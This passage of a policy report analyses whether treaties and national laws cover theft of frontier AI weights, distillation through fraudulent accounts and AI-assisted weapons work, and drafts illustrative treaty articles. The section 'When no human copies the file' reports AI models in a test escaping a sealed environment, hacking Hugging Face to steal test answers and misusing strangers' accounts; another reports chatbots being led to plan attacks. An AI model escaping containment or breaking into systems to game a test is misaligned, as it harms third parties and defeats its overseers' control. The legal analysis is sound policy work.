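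Extradition is narrower, because the Budapest Convention provides for it only for the offences the convention defines, and only if both states can punish the act with a year or more in prison. A trade secret charge would have to rely on an ordinary extradition treaty. States have also agreed a protocol to speed up cross-border access to electronic evidence, but in June 2026 it had four parties, one fewer than it needs to take effect.

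### What remains uncovered

The table shows how these laws would probably apply to four people who end up with a stolen model, assuming the states involved are parties to the treaties and the UN convention is in force.

| Person | Budapest Convention | UN Convention against Cybercrime | US trade secret law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider who breaks in and copies the weights | Covered, as illegal access | Covered, as illegal access | Covered, if he wants someone to profit |
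| Employee who copies a file he may open | Depends on how each state reads "without right" | The same | Covered, if he wants someone to profit |
| Buyer who knows the copy is stolen | Not covered, unless he helped with the break-in | Possibly covered, as laundering | Covered, if he wants to profit from it |
| Stranger who downloads a copy the thief has published | Not covered | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |

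**Receiving a stolen copy.** Neither cybercrime treaty has an offence of receiving stolen data. However, the UN convention requires states to punish the laundering of proceeds of crime, and it defines property to include intangible assets. A buyer who knows that a model came from a hacked server might therefore be guilty of acquiring criminal proceeds, but only if national courts treat a file of weights as an asset and the original copying was an offence the treaty covers. The Amended Physical Protection Convention has a similar gap for dealers in stolen plutonium. The gap matters more for weights because every buyer can copy and resell them.

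**Insiders with lawful access.** Britain and the United States are both parties to the Budapest Convention, but their courts treat employees who misuse their access differently. In 1999 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, considered an American request to extradite a man whose accomplice worked at American Express. She had used her work login to look up customers' accounts outside her assigned cases. The Lords held that this was unauthorized access, and added that permission to view data does not necessarily include permission to copy it. Under that reasoning, an engineer who is allowed to use weights but takes them home without permission could be guilty of unauthorized access in Britain, though not in the United States under *Van Buren*. Ding also used access that his employer had given him, and at least one of the known leaks of weights began with an authorized user, so theft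 by insiders may be the most common kind.

American sentences for stealing trade secrets depend heavily on money. The federal guidelines increase the recommended term with the owner's loss, which can include the cost of developing the secret. A thief who took a frontier model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train could therefore face a long sentence. Stealing a small model built to design viruses could bring a shorter one, because that model might cost much less to develop even if it were more dangerous. Judges can give some weight to the danger. In February 2026 another federal judge sentenced Peter Williams, a manager at a defence contractor, to 87 months for selling eight hacking tools to a Russian broker. Williams had pleaded guilty to theft of trade secrets, the same offence as Ding's, and the judge said the theft "necessarily implicates national security", according to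 the US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. But Williams had also caused a loss of $35 million, so the danger can't fully explain the length of his sentence. The Budapest Convention requires only "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" penalties that include imprisonment. A state could satisfy it with a short maximum term for every kind of illegal access, whatever the intruder took.

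Most states have some law against hacking, so the larger problem is that a state outside both the Budapest Convention and the UN cybercrime convention has made no promise in either to preserve evidence, extradite a suspect or consider a prosecution. China, India and Russia are not parties to the Budapest Convention. South Korea, which has a large AI and chip industry, is one of 13 states that had been invited to join but had not done so by June 2026. China and Russia signed the UN convention in Hanoi, but it does not yet bind them. Ding was in California when the FBI arrested him. If he had already moved to Shanghai, the United States could have indicted him and sanctioned his company, but it has no extradition treaty with China.

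## Could a treaty define the theft of frontier weights?

A treaty could define the ordinary theft of frontier weights in less than a page. An offence modelled on the nuclear theft clause would cover an engineer who copies a secret model and a hacker who sells one, provided it was worded to include copying that leaves the original in place. It wouldn't cover a company that trains its own model on the outputs of a rival's. It also wouldn't cover a model that copies itself, because a crime needs a person to commit it.

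### Which models would the treaty protect?

Plutonium has a fixed definition because an isotope doesn't change, but "frontier" is a relative term, and a model that was at the frontier two years ago may be unremarkable today. Lawmakers have mostly dealt with this by counting the arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in its highest-risk class if training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53, a frontier AI safety law enacted in 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 and includes later rounds of training in the total.

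Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of text it read can estimate the figure. Training takes roughly six operations for each weight in use and each token, the fragment of a word that a model reads. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that its V3 model of December 2024 uses 37 billion weights at a time and read 14.8 trillion tokens in its main round of training:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

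V3 was one of the strongest open-weight models of its day, yet it was well below both lines.

One reason is that developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. If efficiency improves threefold a year, performance that once took 10^26 operations will take 10^26 ÷ 3^t after t years, or about 1.2 × 10^24 after four. The threefold rate is a reasonable assumption. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computing needed for a given level of language performance had halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold improvement each year. Their plausible range was 5 to 14 months, which over four years means a reduction of anywhere from about 11-fold to about 780-fold.

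| Assumed improvement | Needed after two years | Needed after four years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold a year (halving every 14 months) | 3.0 × 10^25 | 9.3 × 10^24 |
| Threefold a year | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| 5.3-fold a year (halving every 5 months) | 3.6 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^23 |

At the threefold rate, a model trained with computing at the EU's line will, in about two years, match what once took ten times as much. A fixed line therefore misses a growing number of capable models. It also catches a growing number of ordinary ones, because chips get cheaper and companies train routine products with amounts of computing that were once exceptional. The European Commission can change the EU's figure without a new law. California's figure is in the statute, although a state agency must recommend updates every year from 2027. If a treaty required a formal amendment to change the number, its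 parties could wait a decade, as those to the physical protection convention did for their amendment.

A definition based on capability would match the danger more closely. The treaty might protect any model that could substantially help an untrained person make a pathogen. But prosecutors would then have to prove what the model can do, perhaps with test results that the developer wants to keep secret, and the accused could claim not to have known. Rare capabilities can also become common quickly. In September 2026 an American developer reported that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. The developer rated it as comparable to Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026).

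An official list would give the clearest warning of which models are protected. The UN drug treaties use schedules of substances, which a UN commission can change by vote, and the United States already applies export licences to individual models. But a list could miss the models most worth stealing, because governments may not have heard of them. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed a research prototype that was more capable than its public models and that it had never intended to release (OpenAI, 2026). A developer might not want to tell a dozen foreign governments that such a model exists.

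H.R. 8283, a bill before the US Congress, defines the protected model by its secrecy and uses none of the three methods. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), defines a "closed-source AI model" as one whose owner does not willingly share the weights, sets terms for its use, and gives outsiders access only through an interface the owner controls. A court could check all of this without running the model. However, the definition seems to assume that outsiders have some access, so it might not cover a prototype that only the developer's staff can use. It also protects only American owners, which no other country would accept in a treaty.

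Secrecy is the best starting point for defining a theft offence, because it separates a stolen copy from one that anybody may download. But thousands of companies have harmless private models, so a treaty that relied on secrecy alone would oblige states to extradite people for stealing a shop's customer-service chatbot. A fairly low compute threshold would exclude most of these models. It wouldn't affect open-weight models, which the secrecy test already excludes. A short list could then add small specialised models that fall below the threshold, such as one built to design viruses.

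The offence should require the thief to know that he is taking weights the developer hasn't published, but not how many operations were used to train them. Otherwise a thief who was careful not to find out the number would have a defence.

### From copying to publishing

Copying has to be the central act, because "taking" suggests that the owner has lost something. Copying can be slow. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte, which takes about 22 hours to upload at 100 megabits per second. Security staff may well interrupt a thief halfway, so the treaty needs an offence of attempt, as the nuclear treaties have. It should also cover a partial copy if someone could use it.

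The treaty also needs to criminalize receiving and keeping a copy. These offences would close the gap that the nuclear treaties leave for buyers of stolen material, and would help with the timing problem that weakened the espionage case in *United States v. Ding*. The treaty should also specifically mention both passing a copy on and publishing it, the most damaging of these acts.

However, the offences of keeping and passing on stolen weights need a limit. After a leak, thousands of curious people may download the weights within days. No state could prosecute them all, and a treaty that made each of them an international offender would soon lose respect.

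The drafter must also choose whether to punish theft as such or possession for a harmful purpose.

### Two illustrative articles

The drafts below are illustrations written for this report. Each would need the usual clauses on attempts, accomplices and people who knowingly contribute to a group's crime.

A treaty could make it an offence to intentionally and without lawful authority copy protected weights from the developer or from anyone who holds them with the developer's permission, or to receive, keep, pass on or publish a copy knowing that it left the developer's control without authority. "Protected weights" would mean all or a usable part of an AI model's weights, including a compressed or altered copy, if the developer has not published them and the model either took more than 10^25 operations to train or is listed in an annex. The parties could change that figure and the annex by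 a two-thirds vote. It would not be an offence to receive, keep or pass on a copy that is already available to the public, or to receive a copy and keep it only long enough to report it to the developer or the authorities.

> **Purpose article**
>
> A person commits an offence by possessing the weights of an AI model with intent to use the model to cause death, serious bodily injury, or substantial damage to property or the environment. This applies even if the developer has published the weights or the person obtained them lawfully.

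The purpose article differs from the Nuclear Terrorism Convention in two ways. First, it drops the convention's requirement that the offender possess the material "unlawfully". Anyone may possess an open-weight model, so that requirement would exclude most of the people the article is meant to cover. Second, it states that the offender must plan to use the model itself, while the convention doesn't spell this out for radioactive material. Without that condition, someone who planned a stabbing would be guilty because he had a small language model on his phone.

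Even with those changes, prosecutors would have little evidence to support a charge under the purpose article. Caesium found in a garage is itself a reason to suspect the owner, because hardly anyone has an innocent reason to keep it there. Millions of people have downloaded models, so having one is no reason for suspicion. Prosecutors would depend almost entirely on proof of what the person was thinking, and the article could easily become a law against bad intentions.

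The table shows how the two articles would apply to six cases.

| Case | Theft article | Purpose article |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer uploads his employer's secret model to a personal account, to start his own company | Guilty | Not guilty |
| A hacker steals a secret model and sells it to a broker | Hacker guilty; broker guilty if he knows where it came from | Guilty only if they plan harm or knowingly help someone who does |
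| A researcher downloads a leaked copy to test its safety | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| A company uses false accounts to collect a model's answers and trains its own model on them | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| A hobbyist removes the safeguards from an open-weight model | Not guilty | Guilty only if he means to do harm with it |
| A model copies itself out of its developer's systems without human help | Nobody is guilty of the copying | Nobody is guilty |

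The engineer's and the hacker's are the cases most likely to arise under a treaty, and only the theft article deals with them properly. The prosecutor would need the server logs, proof that the accused controlled the account, and a witness from the developer to testify that nobody had given permission. The engineer is guilty even if his company fails and he never runs the model.

What the researcher may do with the file depends on when he gets it. Once it is on a public website, he may download it, study it and share it with a colleague, but he may not post it on a new site. If he gets it earlier, from a private chat group with 200 members, the exception for public copies probably doesn't protect him, and he would have to report the copy and then delete it. The draft doesn't say how large a group must be before its members count as the public, so a court would have to decide. A fixed number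 would only encourage thieves to keep their groups just below it.

### Distillation through false accounts

In distillation, a company asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The resulting weights are different, and the original file never leaves the developer's servers, so the theft article doesn't apply. The boundary is slightly blurred, because queries can also reveal some of a model's actual weights. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered one layer from each of two small OpenAI models through the company's public interface for less than $20, though a single layer isn't usable on its own.

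Developers regularly distil their own large models to make cheaper ones, but unauthorized distillation alarms American officials. On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a joint advisory about it. According to MeriTalk, the agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* reports that the advisory also recognised distillation as a legitimate research technique.

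In February, Anthropic had reported 16 million exchanges with its Claude models across 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Lawfare. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy customer could easily generate, so no single account would have to look suspicious. A prosecutor would need to prove that one company was behind thousands of these accounts.

H.R. 8283 is the most developed attempt to define this conduct in law. It calls it a "model extraction attack", meaning the unauthorized extraction of a closed model's capabilities in order to build or improve another model. The questioning must also meet at least one of these conditions:

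- it gets around technical, contractual or geographic limits on access
- it relies on fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorized credentials
- it breaks terms of use that specifically forbid training other models on the outputs.

Officials may infer the purpose from circumstances such as the number and pattern of the questions, coordination between accounts, and how the timing fits another model's development.

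The remedies are administrative and would not make extraction a crime. The State Department would publish a list of foreign attackers, and a government committee would vote on whether to add those who continue to the Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it. The president could also freeze an attacker's property in the United States. Criminal penalties would apply only to people who broke the sanctions, for example by continuing to do business with a company whose property the president had frozen.

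The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 43–0 to approve an amended version of the bill, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). In June the bill's sponsor, Bill Huizenga, offered the text again in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which would put the Commerce Department in charge of the list. Congress had apparently not passed the bill by mid-November, when Hansen (2026) urged it to do so in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

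The bill's definition would make a poor treaty crime, mainly because its last condition depends on terms of use, which are private contracts that differ between companies and can change at any time. 何 (2026) points out in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* that this makes them a shaky basis even for sanctions. They would be a worse basis for prison sentences. If a treaty adopted the definition, a company could create an extraditable offence by changing its terms. The same article describes a narrower test that would require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. That is closer to what criminal law normally punishes, and fraud law in many countries may already cover part of it.

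Sanctions also allow bargaining, which a duty to extradite or prosecute does not. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* defends the bill's optional sanctions because a president can withhold them if Chinese laboratories stop. A state that caught someone suspected of a treaty offence would still have that duty, even if the two governments had just settled the dispute. The evidence is also incomplete. Just Security, which favours tough measures, accepts that the public record does not show how much any particular Chinese laboratory depends on distillation.

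If a rival can get most of a model's abilities by asking it questions, a theft offence that leaves out distillation protects less than it appears to. White House officials think existing hacking and trade secret laws can't cope with extraction on this scale, according to 何. But countries agree fairly widely that breaking into a server and carrying off a file is wrong, and don't agree about learning from a product's answers, so a treaty that tried to settle both questions might fail to settle either.

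### When no human copies the file

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and the unreleased prototype, and the company had made them less likely to refuse for the test. They were supposed to work in a sealed environment with no direct internet access. According to OpenAI, the models found a previously unknown flaw in the one program that connected the environment to the outside, used it to move through the company's research network, and reached a machine that was online.

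The models then inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might have the answers to the test. They broke into its servers with stolen credentials and further unknown flaws, and took the answers from its database. They also used strangers' exposed accounts on other services, one as a relay and another to store data. According to The Record, Hugging Face found that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but found no sign of tampering with the public models it hosts.

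OpenAI reports no copying of weights, but the incident makes that possibility less remote. The models escaped a closed environment, broke into other companies' computers and stored data outside, which are several of the steps that copying would require. A frontier model's weights would be harder to move than a set of test answers because the file is much bigger, and running them would require finding enough chips.

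If a model did copy its own weights to an outside account, the theft article would apply to a person who told it to, because he would have used the model as a tool. If nobody told it to, there would be no offender, because the model isn't a person in law and the engineers who ran the test didn't intend the copying. American hacking law also requires intent, and no court has decided how to find intent when a program causes the intrusion, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. The question also applies to Anthropic, which disclosed soon after OpenAI's announcement that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during similar tests (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026, *AI Gone Rogue*).

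The theft article can still cover what people do after a model escapes. Paragraph 1(b) applies to anyone who keeps a copy "knowing that it left the developer's control without authority", and it doesn't require a human thief. A cloud company that discovers an escaped model on its servers must report it, and commits an offence if it keeps the file instead. If the article had referred to "stolen" weights, the company could have argued that nobody stole them.

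The escape itself calls for a different kind of rule. The law firm Mishcon de Reya asks whether it should be an offence to release such a system negligently or recklessly. On 23 July two members of Congress proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to have the technical means to throttle their systems, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, decided not to take legal action for now but wants the law changed. The Amended Physical Protection Convention requires states both to have nuclear material guarded and to punish people who steal it. A treaty on weights could likewise oblige states to make developers contain their models. That would be a much bigger commitment than creating a criminal offence, because states would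 have to supervise the developers.

### Security research and open publication

The theft article doesn't cover most of the work security researchers do when they look for flaws in AI systems without permission. A researcher who tricks a model into giving forbidden answers, or who reports an unlocked server, hasn't copied any weights. Researchers might still fear that a theft offence would make their work legally risky, since many of them work without permission and already worry about hacking laws.

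The difficult case is a tester who proves that a flaw is real by using it. If he downloads the whole model, he commits the offence, even if he deletes it the next day. He could normally convince the developer by copying only a harmless test file, or a fraction of the weights too small to count as a usable part. Still, the draft is stricter here than it has to be. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the hacking statute, and a treaty could contain a similar exception. The drafter would have to weigh that exception against the risk that every thief caught with a copy would claim to have been testing the developer's security.

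The objection about open publication is easier to answer. A developer has the authority to publish its own model, and the treaty would no longer protect the weights once they were published. Downloading them would therefore not be theft, even if the user broke the licence. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, some Chinese developers now require large commercial users of their open-weight models to negotiate separate agreements. A company that ignored this requirement may be sued, but the theft offence would not provide grounds for an extradition request.

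That protection also exempts some harmful conduct. The committee reports that anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. A hobbyist who did so and put the result online, with no wish to hurt anyone, would commit no offence under either article, though he might do more harm than a thief who hid a stolen model on a hard drive.

Making it a crime to remove safeguards would be a mistaken way to fix this. After the July break-in, Hugging Face's security team tried to use frontier models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded attack events. The records were full of attack commands, so the models' safety filters blocked much of the work, and the team had to use an open-weight model on its own machines. Defenders sometimes need a model that doesn't refuse, and a treaty can't easily distinguish their copy from a criminal's. States that want to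 restrict the publication of dangerous models will have to regulate developers directly, which a theft offence doesn't help them do.

### Why nobody can return stolen weights

Article 18 of the Nuclear Terrorism Convention requires a state that seizes radioactive material after an offence to make it harmless, hold any nuclear material under IAEA safeguards, and follow the agency's recommendations on guarding it. When the case is over, the state must normally return the material to the state that owns it, the state whose national or resident owns it, or the state from which the offender took it. If the law prevents its return, the state holding it may use it only for peaceful purposes.

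Almost none of this works for stolen weights. The developer still has its own copy, so there is nothing to return, and deleting the copy police find leaves any others intact.

Deletion also destroys evidence. Investigators can partly solve this by first recording the file's hash, a short code calculated from its contents and practically unique to it. If the developer's original has the same hash, the two files are identical, and the court need not keep the model. But changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, so if the thief had trained the model even a little further, experts would have to compare the weights directly.

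A treaty on weights would also create a danger that Article 18 doesn't have to deal with. If police seize a foreign company's best model, their government then has it too. Inspectors can weigh returned plutonium to see whether any is missing, but a government could copy a seized model before deleting it and leave no such trace. The treaty could forbid states to run, study or copy what they seize, and let the developer send someone to witness the deletion, but neither rule would reassure a company whose model was held by a rival power.

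These problems weaken the case for a theft offence, but it still stands. States punish espionage even though people who steal secrets can't give them back either. An offence of keeping a stolen copy would also put pressure on the cloud companies from which most thieves would have to rent chips, because a company would commit an offence if it kept the file after the developer had identified it as stolen. This would work best in the first hours after the theft. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that people can adapt a downloaded model, rename it and build it into other products, and that tracing the results is far harder than finding a piece of equipment.

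A stolen model also loses value over time. If an open-weight model can match a secret one at building cyber exploits within five months, a thief who has to hide for a year gains little in that field beyond what he does with the model in the meantime. It therefore matters less that police can't recover every copy, but even a perfectly enforced offence might provide only a few months before anyone could download something just as dangerous.

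## Does building weapons with AI need an offence of its own?

Once anyone can download a dangerous model, an offence of theft no longer helps much, and the law has to deal with what people do with the model. That doesn't necessarily require an AI offence. A ban on making nerve agents applies whether the maker learned how from a chatbot, a textbook or a former colleague. The larger gap in the treaties, which long predates AI, is that states have no general duty to extradite or prosecute people who make biological or chemical weapons. The most useful new offence aimed specifically at AI would be a narrow one that covers people who supply a model to someone they know is planning to make such a weapon.

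### What is already a crime, whatever the tool

The Nuclear Terrorism Convention makes it an offence to build a nuclear or radioactive device with intent to cause serious harm. The offence applies however the builder learned to do it, including with help from an AI model.

The law on biological and chemical weapons is less complete. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 mainly restrict states. They cover individuals indirectly, by requiring each state to prohibit on its own territory whatever the state itself may not do. The chemical convention also requires criminal penalties, which must apply to the state's nationals anywhere in the world. But Meselson and Robinson (2004), in *A Draft Convention to Prohibit Biological and Chemical Weapons*, point out that neither convention requires a state to give its courts power over a foreigner who made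 such weapons abroad, and that neither has rules on extradition.

The 1997 Terrorist Bombings Convention requires states to extradite or prosecute suspects, and it covers devices that release toxins, germs or poisonous chemicals as well as bombs. But the offence consists of placing or setting off the device in a public place, a government building, a transport system or other infrastructure. Someone still growing bacteria in a flat has probably not committed it, unless a court regards the work as an attempt.

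UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, requires every member state to outlaw the manufacture, possession, transfer and use of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by non-state actors, along with attempts, assistance and financing. It does not require states to extradite or prosecute someone suspected of doing any of this abroad.

| Instrument | Weapons | Acts by individuals that states must outlaw | Duty to extradite or prosecute |
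|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Terrorism Convention | Nuclear and radioactive | Making, possession and use, with a harmful purpose | Yes |
| Terrorist Bombings Convention | Explosive, chemical, biological and radioactive | Use against public places and infrastructure | Yes |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Biological | Development, production, stockpiling and acquisition | No |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Chemical | The same, and use | No |
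| Resolution 1540 | Nuclear, chemical and biological | Manufacture, possession, transfer, use and assistance | No |

Suppose a Canadian makes a nerve agent in Brazil and flees to Kenya before using it. Kenya must have a law against making nerve agents, but the law need not apply to a Canadian who made one in Brazil. If it doesn't, and Kenya has no extradition treaty with either country, he may be safe there. If he had built a dirty bomb instead, and all three states had joined the Nuclear Terrorism Convention, Kenya would have to extradite him or submit the case to its prosecutors.

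Two newer treaties close part of this gap, but only for ships and aircraft. The United Nations' 2019 collection of counter-terrorism treaties contains no suppression convention for biological and chemical weapons in general, and none appears to have followed.

### Two attempts to close the gap

The Harvard Sussex Program, a research group on chemical and biological weapons directed by Matthew Meselson and Julian Robinson, began drafting such a convention in 1996. Its draft would make it a crime for anyone knowingly to develop, produce, acquire, keep, transfer or use these weapons, to prepare to use them, or to assist "in any way" with any of this. A state that found a suspect on its territory would have to extradite or prosecute them, regardless of their nationality or where they had acted. The assistance clause, though written in the 1990s, would already cover a person who knowingly provided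 an AI model for a weapons project.

The draft drew some official interest. Meselson and Robinson report that the Netherlands presented it to a working group of the Council of the European Union in January 2002, and that Britain listed it that April among eleven possible measures against biological weapons. In November the Foreign Office told Parliament it was still willing to see the idea taken forward. Meselson and Robinson thought the General Assembly's legal committee might agree on a text within a year, but no government appears to have formally proposed one there.

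Russia made its own proposal in March 2016, at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. At first it covered only chemical terrorism, according to UN Geneva's *Conference on Disarmament Hears Statements by Russia, Sri Lanka, United States, Italy* (2016). Article 2 of that draft punished the use of a chemical weapon to kill or injure people, according to the text quoted in Morning Star's *How a toxin weapons control initiative at the UN bombed*. By May Russia had added biological terrorism.

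The American delegation replied that existing instruments were enough and that the gap was in implementing them, according to a UN Geneva meeting summary (2016). Norway made the same argument, and Germany preferred existing measures for the time being. Morocco and Switzerland were open to the idea, and Syria, whose forces had been accused of using chemical weapons, supported it. Russia answered that Resolution 1540 was mainly about non-proliferation, and that some situations had proved impossible to resolve through existing channels.

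Both sides had a point. Better implementation would give more states a law against making nerve agents. But in the example above, Kenya could implement every existing instrument perfectly and still have no obligation to prosecute.

Russia probably hurt its case by taking it to the Conference on Disarmament. The Conference works by consensus and had not produced a treaty in twenty years, and part of Russia's argument was that the Conference had nothing else to do. The United States also doubted that it was the best venue (UN Geneva's *Conference on Disarmament Opens Second Part of Its 2016 Session*, 2016). A year after the first draft, Russia was still asking only for "pre-negotiations" (TASS's *Russia suggests Conference on Disarmament discuss problem of bio and chemical terrorism*, 2017), and the proposal apparently went no further.

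### What people have asked AI to do

US federal investigators posing as ordinary users recently got four leading chatbots, including Claude and ChatGPT, to help plan a bombing meant to kill many people and an attack on the power supply, as Meyer (2026) reported in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks*. In late August, Montreal police arrested a teenager suspected of planning a school attack and alleged that he might have used AI to plan it, according to ICCT's *"Tell me how to make a bomb": Terrorist use of conversational AI*. Elgan's newsletter *Rogue actors are already creating bioweapons using AI* (2026) describes a report in which Anthropic said that people in Yemen, whom Elgan takes to be the Houthis, had used its coding tool to work on missiles. The newsletter also mentions attempts to develop biological weapons.

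This is good evidence that people seek such help and that safeguards sometimes fail, but much weaker evidence of how much closer the help would have brought them to a weapon, since someone with a plan must still get the materials and make them work. The case for a new offence therefore depends on whether existing law misses anyone who deserves punishment.

### Three laws about tools and instructions

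Legislators have faced similar questions about bomb manuals, hacking software and programs that generate images of child abuse, and they chose three different kinds of offence.

| Law | Conduct | Object | Mental element | Protection for legitimate work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title 18, US Code, section 842(p)(2) | Teaching, demonstrating or distributing information | How to make or use explosives, destructive devices or weapons of mass destruction | Intends the information to serve a federal crime of violence, or knows that the recipient intends this | No separate exception |
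| "Misuse of devices": Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, Article 11 of the UN Convention against Cybercrime | Making, selling, obtaining, distributing or possessing | Programs designed or adapted primarily for hacking offences; passwords and access codes | Intends that someone use the item for such an offence | Saving clause, for example for authorised testing |
| Section 46A of Britain's Sexual Offences Act 2003 | Making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering | Anything made or adapted to create child abuse images | No harmful intent required, but some defendants can escape liability by proving that they had no cause for suspicion | Defences for crime prevention, intelligence agencies and the regulator Ofcom |

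Section 842(p) carries a maximum sentence of 20 years. Congress passed it in 1999, after a debate that began with the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995. Within hours of the attack, someone had posted instructions for a similar bomb online, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003).

The misuse-of-devices articles are the only ones of the three that bind states to each other. The United Nations version has little force so far. It needs 40 ratifications, and in the summer of 2026 *Verdrag van de Verenigde Naties tegen cybercriminaliteit*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank, listed only three, from Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. Azerbaijan has also reserved the right not to treat minor cases as crimes unless they cause serious harm, though this reservation does not cover distributing passwords and access codes. Making hacking software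 could therefore be a crime in one state party but only a non-criminal violation in another.

Britain's offence is the only one of the three written with AI models in mind. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds it to the 2003 Act, with a maximum of five years in prison. The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but only some of its provisions took effect on 29 June, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). In August the government's legislation website still listed section 72 as not yet in force, so no court can have tested the offence yet.

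### Using AI to plan a weapon

An offence of planning a weapon with AI would treat two equally dangerous people differently. Suppose two men each intend to poison a crowd, and one asks a chatbot how while the other spends a month in a library. If only the first has committed a crime, the law is punishing him for how he did his research.

A better offence covers preparation by any means. Britain already has one in section 5 of the Terrorism Act 2006, which punishes any conduct in preparation for an act of terrorism with up to life imprisonment. The Harvard Sussex draft would similarly punish preparations to use biological or chemical weapons. Either offence would apply to both men once a prosecutor could prove their intent.

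AI may make that proof easier. A chatbot's records can show what a suspect asked and when, and he may have typed out his purpose. Prosecutors of Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, lacked that kind of evidence of what he intended when he took the files. But people also lie to chatbots. A poisoner who claims to be writing a novel may leave the same record as a real novelist, and the investigators whom Meyer describes would have looked like terrorists from their questions alone. A court would usually need other evidence, such as purchases or a makeshift laboratory. Someone who runs an open-weight model on his own computer may leave no conversation for the police to find.

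### Supplying a model to someone with a plan

The case for a new offence is stronger for suppliers, because a supplier may not want the attack to happen. The Nuclear Terrorism Convention covers a supplier who knows that a group intends to commit one of the convention's offences. No general suppression convention does the same for biological or chemical weapons, although Resolution 1540 requires states to outlaw assistance.

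*United States v. Arthur* (2025) shows how such an offence can work. Christopher Arthur sold manuals on improvised explosives and other tactics from his home in North Carolina. An FBI informant said that federal agents would be coming back to his house and that he wanted to be ready, and Arthur spent three hours teaching him how to attack them with explosives. A jury convicted Arthur under section 842(p), among other charges, and he received 25 years in prison, 20 of them for the teaching. The US Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit upheld the conviction in December 2025 by two votes to one. The case was apparently one of the first prosecutions under that part of the statute in 26 years.

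Arthur argued that the law punished too much protected speech. The majority replied that the First Amendment doesn't protect someone who teaches bomb-making to a person he knows is planning violence, because he is in effect helping to commit the crime. Judge Gregory, dissenting, noted that the statute covers information that relates even "in part" to explosives and doesn't require the teacher to want a crime committed. A physics professor who had received a threatening letter from a student might therefore cancel a lecture on combustion.

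A month later, the same court vacated a lecturer's remaining convictions in *United States v. Al-Timimi* (2026). He had made inflammatory statements to young Muslim men days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but had not encouraged a specific, imminent crime or explained exactly how to commit one, according to Harrison's *4th Circ. Frees Man Convicted For Speech After 9/11* (2026). A treaty offence would be most likely to survive a challenge in American courts if it covered only practical help to a particular person with a known plan.

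That limit also resolves the hardest question about open-weight models, which is whether a company commits a crime by publishing its weights to millions of people when it can be almost certain that a few will misuse the model. The bill the Senate passed in 1995 might have covered a publisher of explosives manuals in the same position, because it applied to anyone who knew that the information would be used for a crime. The Justice Department recommended requiring knowledge about "a particular recipient", and the final law does so. Someone who publishes to the world is then guilty only if he intends the crime himself.

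The Fourth Circuit also held that the teacher must have the knowledge when the teaching takes place. If a man sends a bomb-making book to ten people and one of them later reveals a murderous plan, the sender has committed no offence. Sending someone the weights of a model is similar, because the supplier's part is over once the file arrives. But a company that hosts a chatbot provides something new with each answer. If its staff learn on Tuesday that a customer is planning a poisoning and leave his account open, they have knowingly supplied whatever he gets on Wednesday.

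A treaty would have to improve on section 842(p) in two ways. The statute covers "information", and a court might not accept that a general-purpose model is information about weapons, so the treaty should expressly mention tools and access to them. It should also punish a supplier who *believes* that the recipient is planning a weapon. Arthur's student was an informant and presumably never meant to kill anyone. This wasn't raised on appeal, but a defendant could argue that nobody can know of a plan that doesn't exist. Unless the treaty covers belief, undercover officers would be much less useful against suppliers than they have been against nuclear smugglers.

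### Removing safeguards for a weapons purpose

A separate offence of removing safeguards to build a weapon would add very little. A plotter who strips the safeguards from his own copy is preparing an attack, and an offence of preparation covers him. A technician who does it for the plotter, knowing why, is a supplier. If the police arrest the technician before he hands over the altered model, he may be guilty of attempting to supply it. Adding the word "adapt" to the supply offence, as the misuse-of-devices articles and the British offence do, would be simpler, because prosecutors wouldn't have to argue about how close he was to delivery.

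None of this covers a hobbyist who publishes an altered model with no weapon in mind, and an offence broad enough to do so would also cover defenders.

### Possessing a model specialised for weapons

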